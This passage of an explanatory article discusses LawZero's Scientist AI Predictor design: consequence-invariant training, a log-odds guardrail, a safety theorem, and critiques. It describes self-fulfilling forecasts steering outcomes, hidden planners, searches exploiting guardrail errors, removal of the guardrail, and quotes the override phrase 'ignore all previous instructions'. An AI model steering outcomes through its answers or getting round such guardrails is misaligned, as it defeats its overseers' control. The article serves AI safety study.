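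This is plausible where measurements eventually contradict false claims. It is less plausible for claims about something like a politician's motives, which nobody observes directly. "X is true" could then come to mean "well-informed people say X", and the data might never distinguish the two, just as they could not distinguish real leaks from sensor readings at the chemical plant.

The researchers present their reply as a set of premises to test. Developers could check whether the Predictor separates a claim from a report of the claim, whether its answers survive translation and paraphrase, and whether these abilities hold up in fields where it was trained mostly on hearsay. When asked during his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) picked the risk that the unobserved statements drift from their ordinary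 meaning. He said he could not completely rule this out.

### Knowledge the system does not reveal

ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. A neural network may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. For instance, a language model might represent internally that a claim is false and still repeat it because people write it. Developers can't simply train the network to report such information, because they often don't know the right answers themselves.

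Bengio claims only a partial solution. If the system sorts statements into true, false and unknown, its confident answers should be right given enough data and computation. It may still answer "unknown" even when the network contains the information to settle the question. This is the safer kind of error for a guardrail, which can block any action it is unsure about. The drawback is that it would also block some harmless actions.

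The Explainer is meant to narrow the gap by putting its reasons into words. The Predictor's probabilities for those statements feed into the final answer, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should show up as an inconsistency. The researchers concede that the network may represent some things that can't be put into words, and that these could in principle bias safety-critical answers while the explanations look coherent. Their response relies on a separate argument that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

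### Predicting a world that contains the Predictor

The white paper suggested asking the system questions about an imaginary world in which its answers have no effect, or in which it doesn't exist. The system could then gain nothing by making self-fulfilling predictions. Critics objected that this would make the predictions worse, because people ask for forecasts to act on them. A world without the system would also differ in smaller ways, such as lacking the electricity use of the system's computers. The white paper itself notes that if the imaginary world contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective.

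The 2026 design instead treats each released answer as an event with consequences. The Predictor must be able to estimate how likely an outcome is if the scaffold releases a particular answer. It treats that answer as an intervention, something set from outside, so the answer can change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones.

Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a traffic jam is likely. If the forecast is 0%, the chance of a jam is 80%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast lowers that chance by six points. A system that didn't account for the effect of its own forecast would announce 80%, and the actual chance would fall to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% would still be correct after drivers heard it.

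A forecast of a bank run may have several self-consistent answers, because forecasting a high probability can cause the panic it predicts. The scaffold chooses among them using explicit, audited criteria, which may include preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. If no answer is self-consistent, it can release the one with the smallest mismatch. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits least about the future. The later paper allows a preference about outcomes, but keeps it in the scaffold and out of the Predictor.

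This meets the objection in principle, since the Predictor now describes a world that includes its own answers. In practice, it has to estimate the effects of announcements nobody has made, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that doing so accurately is an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests creating toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It gives no evidence that this training would carry over to financial markets or elections.

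### What LawZero has built

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains no experiments. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. According to the earlier white paper, nobody had shown that GFlowNets and related methods work at the scale the design needs.

In April 2026 Bengio gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to a summary by Wiblin, the host, LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. One is to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. The other is to fine-tune existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantees, partly because these models have already learned to imitate people, but it could quickly show whether honesty improves without a collapse in ability.

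Bengio expects the Scientist AI to reason better than current models because causal explanations carry over to unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this because AI companies would otherwise be investing in the approach. Bengio answered that they had not yet seen the mathematics and were focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Comparing small models trained from scratch would test Bengio's prediction directly.

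Wiblin's summary gives no results, model sizes or scores for either track. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page is the dropout study, which did not test the Scientist AI design. The page also omits the 2026 safety paper, so it may be missing later results. Training a model from scratch at the scale of today's leading systems would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin, and LawZero would need companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for it.

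## The argument that the Predictor will not pursue goals of its own

An accurate forecaster can still be harmful, because a forecast can change what happens. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also forecasts the result. He can make his forecast come true by predicting a loss and then playing badly.

A system that can only publish numbers can also influence the outcome it predicts, for example when its forecast can set off a bank run. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the published forecast is 30%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate. If developers score each forecast by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, the average error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the 95% forecast. Training on these scores would favor a forecaster that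 causes bank failures, even though nobody intended that.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes such rewards by requiring consequence-invariance, which means that training must never favor a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The requirement covers the training objective, each update of the network and the choice of which saved version to release. A company that released two versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often would break this requirement.

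The Predictor therefore trains on a fixed dataset. Developers may record the effects of its answers as ordinary data for a future version, but those effects can't influence the current one. The Predictor still learns to estimate what its answers would cause, but training treats each answer as set from outside, so the consequences can't push the network toward a different answer.

The researchers also give a mathematical version of the argument, based on swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The chance of moving right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. A forecaster could steer the marker to +5 by announcing 75% whenever it is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. A consequence-invariant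 forecaster can't do this. Steering to +5 requires a forecast of 75% at both +3 and −3, but left and right are mirror images, so its forecasts at those two points must add up to 100%.

The symmetry doesn't prevent steering toward 0, which requires 25% at +3 and 75% at −3. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the researchers do not analyze. The requirement applies to the training process, not to every network it produces. A half-trained network makes lopsided errors and might steer toward +5 by accident, but training can't favor it over a mirror-image network that steers toward −5. The safety theorem concerns how likely such accidents are.

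### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Developers first name a harm, H, such as someone using the system's answers to make a deadly toxin. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it stays silent. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if

log-odds of H after release − log-odds of H after silence ≥ α

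In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a toxin. Suppose that answering would raise the predicted risk of H from 1% to 2%. The log-odds would rise from −4.6 to −3.9, an increase of 0.7, so a guardrail with α set to 0.5 would withhold the answer. Doubling any small risk adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million has the same effect as a rise from 1% to 2%. The rule also depends on silence being the safe default, which it would not be for a system that warns of earthquakes.

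The threshold α applies to a single answer, and a separate limit, A_safe, applies to everything the system releases while it is in use. Small increases can add up, much like the repeated 10% risks in the exploding bandit game. If α is 0.01 and 1,000 answers each add 0.009 to the log-odds of harm, the guardrail blocks none of them, but together they add 9 and multiply the odds of harm by about 8,000. A one-in-a-million risk becomes 0.8%. The researchers therefore also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total within A_safe. They suggest dividing A_safe into a budget for each answer but leave the details to future work.

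A Predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with permanent silence. The posterior determines the size of this increase, so a Predictor that brings about a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no hint of that hazard.

### The safety theorem

A neural network starts with random weights. Training then adjusts them to reduce the loss, which here measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The researchers sort all possible Predictors into bands of roughly equal loss and define two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization, before training begins. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. According to Theorem 5.26, at every step of training,

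probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof bounds the dangerous share within each band. During training, this share is at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. Since no band's share exceeds C_bad × R_shell, the average can't either.

For example, suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialization. If training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1 and offers no protection.

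The researchers acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once its premises are granted, and that neither quantity can be computed in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the risk as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The theorem contains no number, and the claim that the risk is small rests on informal arguments about the two quantities.

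A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not depend on either quantity. If more computation brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior stays within A_safe, then the deployed system is safe in the limit. Any real system will stop training before that limit, and training might produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover this period.

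### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The researchers expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning a game of Go with random moves. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes 100 such moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

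The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

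But a network's errors often have a common cause, and if they aren't independent, the number could be very different. If 1% of the Predictors in a band can't recognize slow psychological manipulation, they might misjudge all 10,000 replies, in which case the dangerous share would be 1%. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect the loss.

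A single error could make the guardrail rule fail. If the Predictor treated its answers as having no effect on the world, it would find a difference of zero every time, and the guardrail would never block anything. The design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm from the system's own answers, which should correct this error. But the protection then depends on the Predictor answering those questions accurately, and no longer on dangerous Predictors being rare.

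### Whether training could favor them

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors, so it could favor them only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to. The researchers suggest comparing networks with the same loss and checking whether any information available to the training procedure, such as the direction of its next update, predicts which are dangerous.

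Skill at planning might be one such link. The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts its data will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed reasoning is more general than rules of thumb. Bengio and his coauthors answer that even a Predictor with a hidden planner would have to misjudge harm repeatedly to be dangerous, and that these errors would raise its loss. But the loss is an average over many kinds of questions, so a network could offset a few wrong answers about harm by being slightly more accurate about everything else.

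Random initialization is also a strange baseline. Random networks almost never predict well, so almost none fall in the low-loss bands where training should end. Nobody can observe what share of the few that do would be dangerous. C_bad then has to account for every relevant difference between these low-loss random networks and the networks that training finds.

The researchers propose a way to test their claim that R_shell is small. Developers would train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would prove little unless the sample were very large. With simple random sampling, developers would need about three billion networks from one group, none of them dangerous, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion networks in that group are dangerous.

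### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem concerns only misalignment that arises within the Predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people who misuse accurate answers. It also doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor or groups of Predictors that interact.

The omission of adversarial queries, which are inputs designed to make the Predictor fail, is a bigger problem for a guardrail. LawZero expects familiar tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions" to have little effect, because contextualization turns them into a record that someone wrote those words. Contextualization wouldn't stop an agent that describes its actions truthfully and searches for gaps in the Predictor's knowledge.

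### Whether a powerful oracle is an agent

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Critics of the 2025 white paper argued that it drew too sharp a line between oracles and agents. A program that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player when someone plays the moves it rates highest. A powerful enough oracle would probably also form hypotheses about itself. If several theories fit the data, it could favor the one whose answers led to a particular outcome, and people might be unable to tell.

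Defenders of the design reply that how agentic a system becomes depends on what its training selects for. An AI trained over several years to raise a company's stock price would almost certainly become a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for chatbots also rewards outcomes, but over much shorter periods. A Predictor whose training scores only the answers themselves is at the least agentic end of this range. An agent would change its answer to get the result it wants, but the Predictor's answer should not depend on how people plan to react to it, except when a prediction is self-fulfilling.

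The 2026 design also limits the Predictor's freedom to choose between theories, because favoring one would depart from the posterior. However, training may not remove every such error. A non-agentic system might also need more computation to reach the same level of ability, and the extra computation could bring some agency back. Experiments would be needed to measure how large this effect is.

### Dangerous answers and added scaffolds

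A truthful answer can be dangerous. If someone asks an oracle how to cure cancer, the most effective plan might involve building a powerful agent. The Predictor gives probabilities instead of plans, but a user could ask it how likely each of thousands of plans is to work, then carry out the most promising one.

The guardrail should withhold dangerous truthful answers if the Predictor foresees the harm, but only if the developers have named that harm. The researchers admit that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition, H, doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not the Predictor's training. However, the guardrail is the main protection against these answers.

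Someone with access to the Predictor could also replace the scaffold. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that no theorem about training can prevent this, so keeping the system non-agentic is a matter of governance. Bengio largely agrees. He told Wiblin that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI, "fend for yourself". He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control, because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

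### Cost, timing and competition

A full-scale Predictor would cost billions of dollars, far more than even the full government pledge. AI companies are also advancing quickly, so the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that relying only on patching current systems would be foolish. He adds that his approach can reuse existing network designs, training methods and much of the same data. His reply is a good argument for funding the research, but it gives little reason to expect the system to be ready in time.

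Even a finished Predictor might lose out to AIs that act. A commenter on Wiblin's summary compares an AI that tells soldiers where to aim with one that fires the gun itself, and an AI business adviser with a company staffed entirely by AIs. A guardrail partly avoids this problem because it leaves the acting to another developer's agent.

### Building an agent from the Predictor

Bengio's longer-term answer is to build an agent himself. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that developers could query the Predictor for how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A scaffold could choose what to do by running this query on many possible actions. Developers could also train a policy, a network that proposes actions directly.

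If developers trained the policy separately from the guardrail, a capable policy might find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as jailbreaks get past a chatbot's safety training. Bengio therefore wants one model to serve as both policy and guardrail. The model would also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

A search for good actions can still exploit the Predictor's errors without any intention to deceive. Suppose 10,000 harmful actions would achieve the user's goal and the Predictor wrongly rates one in a thousand as safe. A search through all of them will find the ten rated safe, and may choose one if harmful shortcuts work better than safe methods. The reliability estimates help only if they flag those ten actions.

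The proposal narrows the claim of non-agency to the Predictor, which could still be free of goals. The whole system would be an agent whose goals people have written down and can inspect. A trained policy is harder to include in this design, because rewarding it for the results of its actions would bring back the training signal that consequence-invariance excludes. Bengio says similar mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper leaves this to future work, and in July LawZero described agentic extensions as current research.
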